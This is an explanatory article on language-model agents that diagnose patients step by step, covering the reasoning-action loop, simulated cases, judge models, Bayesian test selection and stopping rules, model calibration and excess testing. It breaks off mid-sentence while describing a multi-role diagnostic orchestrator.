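# Language-Model Agents That Diagnose Patients Step by Step: Safety and Reliability

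## What is a tool-using diagnostic agent, and how does it work through a case?

A diagnostic agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that gathers evidence about a patient in steps and then commits to a diagnosis. It starts with a sentence or two about the patient. It can then question the patient, order blood tests or scans, and search the medical literature, reading each result before choosing the next request. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that a program outside the model carries out.

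In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) writes that they go beyond conventional decision-support software because they plan toward goals, use tools and adjust to intermediate results. Ardic also found that most of the evidence so far comes from technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with few prospective studies in routine care. Much of what researchers know about these agents therefore comes from simulated cases.

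### From the exam question to the stepwise case

The older way to test a medical language model is the static vignette, a written case that presents the complaint, history, examination and test results all at once. The model must then give a diagnosis, often from a short list of options. Someone has already decided what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that this can make a model look more capable than it is. The model has no chance to order tests indiscriminately, hold on to an early hunch against later evidence (anchoring), or commit to a diagnosis before looking for evidence that could prove it wrong (premature closure).

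Mehandru, Miao and colleagues had made a similar complaint a year earlier in *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (2024). They wanted tests closer to medical students' practical exams, in which a student takes a history and examines a patient while graders work through a long checklist. They said the grading should cover the model's intermediate steps as well as its final output.

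A stepwise case opens with far less information than a vignette. In one that Nori and colleagues built, the agent is told only that a 29-year-old woman came into hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antimicrobial drugs had not helped. It has to request anything else. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) and *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) both tested models in each format and found that they did worse when they had to collect the facts themselves.

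### One turn of the loop

An agent's work on a case is a loop, and each pass through it consists of a thought, an action and an observation. Before the first pass comes the prompt, the written instructions that the model reads at the start. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, published theirs in full. It casts the model as a doctor, asks for exactly one tool call per turn and offers five tools:

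- `ask_patient` puts one focused question about symptoms, history, medicines or exposures.
- `request_exam` asks for a physical finding, a vital sign, a laboratory result or another clinical finding.
- `cxr` fetches the report of the patient's chest imaging.
- `retrieve` searches for general medical knowledge, such as the diagnostic criteria for a disease.
- `diagnosis` submits one primary diagnosis and ends the case.

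The prompt also limits evidence to answers and results about this patient. Anything the model retrieves from the literature is background, and the model must not treat a pending or unavailable test as normal.

Other groups define the agent's actions differently. Nori and colleagues' agents can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, and can send several questions or several tests at once, but not a mix of the two. Hager and colleagues give the model a written history at the start, so it has no patient to question and chooses among a physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. In *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with the history and examination findings and can request only tests.

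Each turn begins with a thought, in which the model reasons in text about what the findings suggest, which conditions remain on the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions still being considered), and what would tell them apart. Hsu and colleagues' agents first write down a ranked differential, then the main uncertainty among the leading candidates, and only then the tests that would reduce it.

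The model then writes the action, which consists of a tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as `request_exam` with "serum lipase". The model cannot carry out the action itself, so separate software reads the request, looks up the result in the patient's file and returns it as text. (In a hospital, the request would have to reach an ordering system, and someone would eventually have to draw the patient's blood.) The returned text is called the observation. The software adds it to the end of the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model, which starts the next turn.

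That growing conversation is the agent's only memory of the case, and it can become too long for the model to process. The models that Hager and colleagues tested could take in about 2,400 words. When a case approached that length, the software prompted the model to summarise each result so far, and if that did not free enough room, it forced a diagnosis. Models can now process much longer texts, so evaluators usually cap the number of turns instead. Dai and colleagues allow 30 turns, and Long and colleagues allow 16. Otherwise, the loop ends when the agent submits a diagnosis.

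### An invented case

The following case and its results are invented. The agent starts with a one-sentence description of a 46-year-old man who has had palpitations, tremor and weight loss for two weeks.

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This looks like an overactive thyroid. Graves' disease is the commonest cause, but an inflamed gland or certain medicines can do the same. | Ask about neck pain, recent infections and medicines | Sore throat a month ago. The front of his neck has ached since, up into the jaw. No medicines. |
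| 2 | Pain is unusual in Graves' disease. Inflammation of the thyroid moves up the list. | Request an examination of the neck and eyes | Thyroid slightly enlarged, firm and very tender. Eyes normal. |
| 3 | Confirm the excess of thyroid hormone and check for inflammation. | Order thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), free thyroxine and a sedimentation rate | TSH almost undetectable. Free thyroxine 3.0 ng/dL (normal 0.8–1.8). Sedimentation rate 74 mm/h, clearly raised. |
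| 4 | Both conditions raise thyroid hormone. A gland in overdrive takes up iodine; an inflamed gland that leaks stored hormone takes up very little. | Order a radioactive iodine uptake test | Uptake of 1% at 24 hours (normal roughly 10–30%) |
| 5 | Low uptake, a tender gland and a high sedimentation rate all fit. Graves' disease would have raised the uptake. | Diagnose subacute thyroiditis | The case ends |

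The question about neck pain was the simplest step, and it contributed much to the diagnosis. If the agent had skipped it, settled on Graves' disease and ordered only thyroid hormone tests, the results would have seemed to confirm Graves', because an inflamed thyroid can produce the same hormone levels. The man might then have received drugs that stop the thyroid from making hormone, which do nothing about hormone leaking from an inflamed gland. However, some clinicians would have been willing to stop after turn 3 and spare him the uptake test.

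The agent could have learned from a literature search before turn 4 that iodine uptake distinguishes the two diseases, but it could not have learned anything about this man's thyroid that way. For this reason, Dai and colleagues keep retrieved knowledge separate from patient findings in their prompt.

### Where the loop comes from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of alternating reasoning and acting. The researchers tested it on non-medical tasks, which were answering questions and checking facts using Wikipedia, playing a text game, and finding products on a shopping site. For the Wikipedia tasks, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The new idea was to treat a thought as another kind of action. A thought adds text for the model to use later, such as a plan, the useful part of a search result, or a note that the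 last search failed and different wording might work better, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. The model learned the format from solved examples that the researchers wrote by hand, six for question answering and three for fact-checking.

On question answering, the loop was only slightly more accurate than acting without thoughts, getting 27.4% of answers exactly right against 25.7%. Reasoning alone, with no searches, did slightly better than either, at 29.4%, but its mistakes were different from the loop's. When Yao and colleagues sorted samples of wrong answers by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the loop's. Unhelpful searches caused 23% of the loop's errors, and faulty reasoning caused another 47%, often with the model stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. An agent diagnosing patients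 on a ward could also run unhelpful searches or get stuck repeating itself.

There is some doubt about why the method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on tasks such as the text game, success depended on how closely the solved examples resembled the new problem. Interleaving thoughts with actions did not produce the gains, and changes as small as a synonym in the examples could hurt performance. These findings are a concern for agents that learn the loop from examples, but less so for the plain agents of Dai and colleagues and Nori and colleagues, whose prompts contain no solved cases. Whether written thoughts help a diagnostic agent seems to depend on the model. When Long and colleagues required a thought before every action, two stronger models collected more of the relevant evidence and diagnosed better, while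 a small one got worse at both.

Agents in 2026 also run the loop differently from older ones, which wrote each action in ordinary prose that software had to extract. Hager and colleagues prompted their models to write "action" followed by a type of request, then "action input" followed by the details. The software stopped the model as soon as it wrote "observation", because otherwise it might have made up the test result. Even so, the models got the format of an action wrong once every two to four patients and called tools that did not exist once every two to five patients.

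Developers now train models to produce tool calls in a fixed format that software can read reliably. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes the process. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of labelled arguments, then the programmer's code runs the request and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies with something other than a tool call. Anthropic advises programmers who are writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from the model's prose to make that decision a tool call instead. OpenAI (2025) shows much the same arrangement for its own reasoning models, with an identifier that links each result to the call that produced it, which is useful when an agent is waiting for several test results.

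Many current models reason before they reply without being told to, but a diagnostic agent also needs to reason between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares two arrangements. In the first, the model thinks once at the start and then makes its calls with no further reasoning. In the second, it can reason again after each result. A diagnostic agent needs the second because each test result might change the plan. The prompt used by Dai and colleagues forbids any text outside the tool call, so the model can think only in its built-in reasoning.

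### The same thing in symbols

Researchers describe stepwise diagnosis as sequential decision-making under partial information, and the notation is short. Let *d* be the patient's true diagnosis, which the agent cannot see. Let o₀ be the opening description. On turn *t* the agent takes an action aₜ and gets back an observation oₜ. By the start of turn *t* it has accumulated a history:

hₜ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

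A policy, π, is whatever turns that history into the next action. Here the policy is the language model together with its prompt. Since a model may act differently on two runs of the same case, the policy gives probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them:

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ)

The case ends on some turn *T*, when the action is a diagnosis, and the evaluator compares that diagnosis with *d*. The full sequence from o₀ to the final action is the trajectory. Dai and colleagues use this formulation with slightly different lettering. Hsu and colleagues add a belief state, bₜ, which is the agent's ranked differential on turn *t*, used in place of the probability of each possible diagnosis given the evidence so far. In the invented case, Graves' disease was first in b₁, and the agent ranked it lower after one answer from the patient.

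The policy has access to hₜ but not to *d*, so if two patients with different diseases have produced identical histories, the agent has no basis for treating them differently. It must either request information that would distinguish them or guess. An agent can also choose badly even when its history contains the decisive finding. This is a fault in π, and more tests may not fix it.

Evaluations usually simplify the problem by keeping the patient's condition fixed. When a hospital record contained several results for the same laboratory test, Hager and colleagues kept only the first, so the patient could not deteriorate while the agent worked. Real patients can deteriorate in that time, and treatment or an invasive test can also change their condition. A good score on a fixed case therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have acted in time.

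### The case simulator and the judge model

In an evaluation, a case simulator holds the patient's file and answers the agent's requests. The simulator can be a simple program. Hager and colleagues matched laboratory requests against a dictionary of test names and synonyms, and imaging requests by type of scan and part of the body. Nori and colleagues instead used a language model, called the Gatekeeper, which follows rules written by physicians. It gives a finding only in reply to a specific question or order, does not interpret results, and rejects vague requests, so an agent has to ask for a complete blood count rather than "blood work".

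The Gatekeeper has the entire case file, including the final diagnosis, so it might give the answer away. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of its replies for hints of the diagnosis. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but, after discussion, decided that none had leaked it. Long and colleagues limit the risk by breaking each file into single facts and splitting the simulator in two. A simulated patient answers each question from at most two of those facts, and a simulated reporter returns test findings word for word. Simulators also differ in what they do when the file has no result for a test, and some make one up.

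String matching is a poor way to score the agent's diagnosis because two doctors can give the same disease different names. Most evaluators instead use a judge model, a second language model that compares the diagnosis with the reference. Nori and colleagues' judge scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5 using a rubric written by physicians. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because a diagnosis that scores at least 4 would lead to largely the same treatment as the reference. A diagnosis that names the right category of disease but gets the cause or site badly wrong scores 3 and counts as incorrect.

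To check the judge, physicians graded 56 of the best agent's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. Agreement between the judge and the physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.70 for the agent's answers and 0.87 for the human doctors'. They disagreed on five answers, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge was too strict, so the judge did not inflate scores overall in this small sample. Hager and colleagues did not need a judge model because their patients had only four possible diseases. They searched each answer for the name of the disease or an accepted equivalent, and counted only the first diagnosis the model gave.

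### Where the cases come from

Many cases come from medical journals. Nori and colleagues converted 304 case discussions that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, and Hsu and colleagues built 2,896 practice cases from reports in an open archive of medical papers. Such reports are convenient because they include a detailed work-up and a stated answer. However, they are hard cases chosen for teaching, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary day in a clinic. A model's training data may also have included them. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases partly for this reason, as many were published after the models' training data ended.

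The main alternative is hospital records, usually from MIMIC-IV, a research database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that covers 364,627 people who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, and their 546,028 hospital stays. The database includes laboratory results, cultures, prescriptions, procedures and billing codes, and researchers can link it to separate collections of clinical notes and chest X-rays.

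The records are de-identified. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team replaced names and other identifiers in the notes with underscores and moved each patient's dates by a random amount, keeping the intervals between events intact. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement to get access. That agreement barred Hager and colleagues from sending records to outside companies, so they could test only models they could download and run themselves, all of them versions of Meta's Llama 2. Their results apply to those models, which were already behind the best commercial ones at the time.

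Hospital records need extensive cleaning before they can fairly test a diagnostic agent. Billing codes list diagnoses in only an approximate order of importance, and Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to rely on that order. Hager and colleagues therefore read the discharge summaries to confirm that each of their 2,400 patients had come in with appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. They excluded patients whose opening history already named the disease. They kept the findings from each radiology report but removed the conclusions, where the radiologist had often stated the diagnosis.

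A patient record contains results only for the tests that the patient's doctors chose to order, and cleaning the data cannot add any others. An agent that investigates the case differently will eventually ask for a result that does not exist.

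## Which test should come next, and when should testing stop?

In the invented thyroid case, the agent ordered an iodine uptake test that some clinicians would have skipped. The final diagnosis can't settle who was right, because a sensible test can come back normal and a pointless one can come back abnormal. A fair standard can use only what the agent knew when it ordered the test. Such a standard needs probability theory to work out how far each possible result should move the agent's estimate, and decision theory to work out whether that movement is worth the burden on the patient.

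### From a test result to a probability

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease depends on both numbers and on the pre-test probability (how likely the disease was before the test).

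Suppose the pre-test probability is 20%, and the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 45%. Among 1,000 such patients, 200 have the disease, and 190 of them test positive. The other 800 don't have it, but 440 of them also test positive. So 190 of the 630 people who test positive (30%) have the disease, compared with 10 of the 370 who test negative (3%).

Bayes' rule gives the same answers with less counting if the probability is first turned into odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each result has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it:

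LR of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.73

LR of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A positive result therefore gives odds of 0.25 × 1.73 ≈ 0.43, or a probability of 30%, and a negative one gives 0.25 × 0.11 ≈ 0.028, or 3%. This test is good for ruling out the disease but poor for confirming it. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability only from 20% to about 22%. If a test's other result is just as weak, the test is low-yield because neither result would change the agent's estimate much.

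Doctors find it hard to estimate the probability of a diagnosis from a test result in their heads, and their success depends on how the information about the test is presented. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes an experiment in which 8% of estimates were successful when the information came as sensitivity and specificity, 34% when it came as likelihood ratios, and 73% when it came as a graph.

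With several results, the agent can multiply the odds by each likelihood ratio, but only if the results are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. Two blood tests that both measure inflammation are not independent in this way, so multiplying their ratios counts much of the same evidence twice. *BayesPath* (2026) studies agents that examine a pathology slide one view at a time, and whose reports on different views tend to repeat the same mistakes. On one set of cancer slides, simply multiplying the evidence together gave the right answer only 31% of the time, and average confidence was 99.6% for right and wrong answers alike. A method that allowed for the reports' reliability got 70% right, with an average confidence of 69% when it was right and 42% when it was wrong.

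### Expected information gain

The agent has to choose a test before it knows the result, so it needs an average over the possible results. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For a single disease with probability *p*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to zero as the agent becomes certain either way. The expected information gain of a test is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) applies this measure to an agent's follow-up questions and credits it to the statistician Dennis Lindley.

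For the test above, the figures are:

| | Chance of this result | Probability of disease | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Positive | 63% | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| Negative | 37% | 3% | 0.18 bits |

The average entropy after the test is 0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.18 ≈ 0.62 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 − 0.62 = 0.10 bits. This gain comes from the negative results. A positive result leaves the agent less certain, because 30% is closer to 50% than 20% is. By comparison, a test with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, has an expected gain of about 0.001 bits.

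With more than two candidate diagnoses, the calculation is the same except that the entropy covers the whole differential. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation in training, scoring a test by how much its result raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct diagnosis. This score requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so it can be used to train a model to choose tests, but it can't be calculated when choosing a test for a new patient.

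### Could the result change the treatment?

Expected information gain treats all uncertainty as equally worth removing. A test that distinguishes between two equally likely cold viruses could yield a full bit of information, even though the patient would get the same advice either way.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, tied the value of a test to the treatment decision instead. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and R the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If no more tests are available, treatment is the better choice when the expected benefit, p × B, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p) × R. Rearranging gives a treatment threshold:

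p* = R / (B + R)

If the benefit of treatment is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%. A patient with a 20% probability of disease would go untreated without the test. A positive result would raise the probability to 30% and justify treatment, while a negative result would not. If the treatment is so toxic that its harm equals its benefit, the threshold rises to 50%, and the patient stays below it after either result. If the drug is very safe and the disease very dangerous, the threshold might be 2%, and the patient should be treated even after a negative result. The test yields 0.10 bits in all three cases, but it can change the treatment decision only in the first.

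The test itself also has a cost, *c*, measured in the same units as B and R. Compared with leaving everyone untreated, testing and then treating those with positive results is worth:

p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × R − c

With B = 3, R = 1 and a 20% probability of disease, this comes to 0.57 − 0.44 − c, or 0.13 − c. The test is worth ordering only if its burden on the patient is less than 13% of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. If c is 0.05, testing is better than leaving the patient untreated when the probability of disease is above about 18%. A similar calculation shows that testing is better than treating without a test when the probability is below about 67%. Pauker and Kassirer called these limits the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should order the test only between the two thresholds, withhold treatment below them, and treat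 straight away above them.

Much of the practical difficulty lies in setting *c*, which covers a test's price, discomfort, risk of injury and delay. The harm from delay depends on the patient. Waiting a day for an iodine uptake result is a nuisance for someone with a sore thyroid, while a day's delay could kill someone with sepsis. Nori and colleagues charge agents one American health system's dollar prices as a stand-in for all of these burdens. A dollar price is easy to look up and often rises with invasiveness, but it doesn't reflect how much more dangerous a delay is for the patient with sepsis.

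The formula above counts the unnecessary treatment of the 440 healthy people in every 1,000 who test positive, but not the follow-up scans and biopsies that some of them would have before treatment. A complete calculation has to include those.

### The stopping rule

An agent can stop at any point and act on what it believes. Let U(bₜ) be the expected value of the best treatment decision it could make now, given its current belief bₜ. If it may also order more tests, the value of its position is:

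V(bₜ) = max { U(bₜ), maxₐ ( E[V(bₜ₊₁)] − c(a) ) }

The first term is the value of stopping. The second is the value of the best available test, where the value of a test *a* is the average value of the agent's position over the possible results, minus the cost of the test. The agent should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second, which means that no remaining test is expected to improve the patient's treatment by more than the test costs.

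V appears on both sides because a test may be useful only as a first step. Suppose the patient is again at 20% and the treatment threshold is 50%. A positive result on the original test alone raises the probability to 30%. A positive result on another, independent test, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises it to 43% on its own. Neither is enough to treat, but positive results on both tests raise the probability to 56%. An agent that looks only one test ahead would order neither, even if the pair were cheap. Looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, so most practical methods accept this limitation.

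An agent commits premature closure if it stops when a remaining test is worth more than its cost, and it overtests if it orders a test that is not. Measuring accuracy alone can miss both errors, because an agent may guess correctly after one question or reach the right diagnosis after ten useless scans.

A fixed confidence threshold is a poor substitute for the rule. An agent that is 60% sure can reasonably stop if every condition left on its list calls for the same treatment, while one that is 95% sure should continue if the other 5% is a heart attack and a quick ECG would help to show it. Nori and colleagues' system nevertheless commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. In the thyroid case, if the pain, the tender gland and the blood tests had already reduced the probability of Graves' disease to a few percent, the rule implies that the disputed uptake test was worthwhile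 only if giving the wrong drugs would be harmful enough to justify a day's wait and a small dose of radiation.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured premature and delayed diagnosis on one scale. They cut 1,050 published case reports into single observations and revealed them in a fixed order. After each observation, the model could wait or choose among ten diagnoses. Three other models independently marked the first observation at which only the correct diagnosis still fitted, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. An answer before that point counted as premature, and waiting beyond it counted as a delay. All nine models tested made substantial timing errors. However, the models lost nothing by waiting, and the marked stopping point ignores treatment, so a doctor who stopped because the last two candidates called for the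 same drug would have counted as premature.

### Early Bayesian programs

Researchers had programmed a version of this rule by the late 1960s. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described an interactive program that chose tests for its user to perform. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) presented a program that weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of further testing and the value of the evidence it might bring. According to Borst's later account, their程序 system stored probabilities linking signs and symptoms to diseases, applied Bayes' rule to them, and selected the next test. *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis* (Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens, 1972) applied the approach to patient interviews. Earlier questionnaires followed fixed branches, so one unusual answer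 could make the program skip an important question.

*MoBayes* (2026) notes that one of the later systems, a simple Bayesian program, outperformed senior surgeons on acute abdominal pain when it received the signs and symptoms in structured form. Pathfinder used a full network of probabilities for lymph node diseases. Programs that aimed to cover most of internal medicine, such as INTERNIST-I, scored diseases by rougher rules.

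That split arose partly because the numbers were hard to supply. A program covering 500 diseases and 2,000 findings needs a million conditional probabilities, and more if it accounts for findings that tend to occur together. Nobody has measured most of them, and the prevalence of each disease varies between clinics. Experts could estimate the numbers for one organ or one complaint, but hardly for all of medicine. Someone also had to enter each patient's findings in the program's own vocabulary.

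A language model removes much of this work. It can read an ordinary clinical note and will estimate almost any of these probabilities on request. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), the model first estimates the probability of a disease. For each available test, it then invents several plausible results for this patient and re-estimates the probability after each one. Ordinary code averages the changes and picks the test with the largest expected gain for its cost. To decide whether to stop, the method compares the patient's probability with a fixed threshold of 50%, which amounts to assuming that Pauker and Kassirer's B and R are equal.

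Most diagnostic agents don't do the calculation; the model reasons in words about what to order next and when it has enough information. *MoBayes* argues that such systems offer neither a calibrated probability nor a principled stopping rule. A model could still make good choices this way, as experienced doctors do, but checking those choices against the standard requires probabilities, and the obvious source is the model itself.

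### Are the models' probabilities good enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five short cases that 553 American clinicians had already answered in a survey. They ran each case 100 times and compared the estimates with ranges from published research. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table gives median estimates for the four cases that described a realistic patient.

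| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Pneumonia, after a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive result | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive result | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
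| Urinary infection, before | 0–1% | 15% | 26% | 20% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The models' estimates were usually closer than the clinicians', but the clinicians did poorly. For pneumonia, the reference ranges imply that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, while both models' median estimates imply a ratio of 7 or 8. The models therefore started with too high a probability and then overrated the test result. For cardiac ischaemia, GPT-4's answers imply a ratio of more than 80, when the true figure is between 2 and 3. o1-preview largely avoided this error. Both models got the urinary case wrong. The question presented it as an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some clinicians noticed this, and Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the label. An agent that acted on its estimate of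 90% would probably order antibiotics for someone whose real probability of infection was at most 8%.

The problem was not arithmetic, since GPT-4 correctly answered 2% in the fifth case, a purely statistical question with the numbers supplied. The median clinician answered 95%. In the version of the study published in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the researchers described o1-preview's overall advantage over GPT-4 as modest.

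Probabilities must also be consistent with each other. The average of the possible post-test probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the pre-test probability. In the worked example, 63% of 30% plus 37% of 3% is 20%. If a model gave 20% before a test, 30% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, either result would make the disease seem more likely, and a worthless test would seem informative. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran this kind of check on GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout by withholding a fact about the patient and then revealing each possible value. The models' answers were typically much less consistent than those of a simple statistical model, and none of the three language models was reliably better than the others.

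Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models act on the probabilities they state. They asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, where the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, knowing its decision as well wouldn't help predict who had the condition. Adding the decision did help, though only slightly for the better models. It reduced the prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For a strong model, then, a stated probability is a fair guide to what it will do, even when the probability is wrong.

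A work-up requires the model to revise its estimate repeatedly, which adds another source of error. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, with and without the model's own previous estimate in the prompt. In their main model, seeing the previous estimate made the new one worse in 46% of assessments and better in 30%. Changing only the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, a starting probability should influence the answer, so that shift is not a mistake in itself. But the previous estimate contained little new evidence, because the prompt already included patient data from the previous 24 hours and all the assessments took place within a day of admission. The model also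 raised its estimate by 45 points for a strong deterioration in breathing but lowered it by only 26 for a matching improvement. Zeng and Zhang tested only small open models, which were barely better than chance at this task, so the sizes of these effects may differ in stronger models.

Feng and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy at the moment of diagnosis. For seven open models, the average gap ranged from 31 to 78 percentage points, and it grew in all seven when the researchers turned on extended reasoning. Part of the increase probably reflects timing, since reasoning made the models answer before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases. The researchers took the confidence values from the models' internal scores for each candidate answer. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns against treating a model's next-word probability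 as a pre-test probability, and measuring confidence another way might have produced different gaps.

The calculation also depends on the differential including the right conditions. A missing disease has, in effect, a probability of zero, which no result can raise, so the agent will assign no value to testing for it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study in which 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, worked through 29 standard cases in stages. Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at producing the differential, which an agent needs to choose its first tests.

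None of these experiments tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, whose estimates may be better. For the models they did test, there is a case for having separate code track the probabilities. *BayesPath* prompted a language model to keep and update its own probabilities after each view of the slide, and in another version warned it that the reports repeat mistakes. On average, neither prompt did as well as separate code that updated the probabilities with a correction for reliability, even with a model about seven times larger.

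## How are agents kept from ordering low-yield tests?

Language models tend to recommend more tests than doctors order for the same patients. *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) describes a comparison led by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel and published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. Aran's team used 200 de-identified notes from real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, and gave 24 AI systems the information each patient had presented with. Each system wrote a plan of care, which the researchers compared with the treating physician's documented plan. They priced every test and referral at 2026 rates for Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

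The 20 general-purpose systems recommended care costing $314 a visit on average, against $97 for the physicians. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the averages for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599. Tests accounted for $176 of the systems' overall average and $71 of the physicians'. Extra specialist referrals added about as much to the gap as extra tests did. The other four systems were built for medicine, but their plans still cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians', according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*.

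The excess testing was concentrated in visits where the physician had ordered no tests, which made up 66.5% of all visits. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system, most often a blood count, a metabolic panel, cholesterol, thyroid-stimulating hormone and haemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months). The physicians' $71 is an average over all visits, so they must have spent about $212 per visit in the third of visits where they did order tests. They were willing to pay for tests once they had decided that the patient needed them.

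Aran's team compares the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Only the test orders are similar, since a model doesn't face lawsuits and so doesn't share that motive.

Even cheap blood panels can do harm by producing abnormal results in healthy people. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a measurement so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. A comprehensive metabolic panel contains 14 measurements. If they varied independently, a healthy person would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. The real figure is lower because some measurements rise and fall together, but many healthy people would still need a repeat test or an explanation.

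The comparison probably overstates the waste somewhat. The physicians had seen their patients, while the systems had only the notes, and a physician may order a test without writing it down. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines in recommending something the physician had left out. Nobody followed the patients to find out which plan would have served them better. The systems also had to write a whole plan at once, whereas a diagnostic agent can wait for one result before deciding on the next test.

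### Telling the model to economise

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Aran's team tried two, and Yesil reports that telling the model to consider costs reduced average spending from 3.2 to 2.5 times the physicians', while telling it to be parsimonious but safe reduced it to 1.4 times. Average spending per visit fell from $314 to roughly $240 with the first prompt and $135 with the second.

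This is a large effect for a change in the prompt alone, and it suggests that much of the excess testing is default behavior that prompting can reduce. However, lower spending doesn't show that the eliminated tests were low-yield. The stricter prompt could have removed reflexive blood panels, some useful tests that the physicians had missed, or both.

### A panel with a budget

Nori and colleagues built restraint into the structure of their system. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is an orchestrator, meaning software that gives one or more models separate roles and combines their output into the next action. In Nori and colleagues' design, a single language model plays five doctors:

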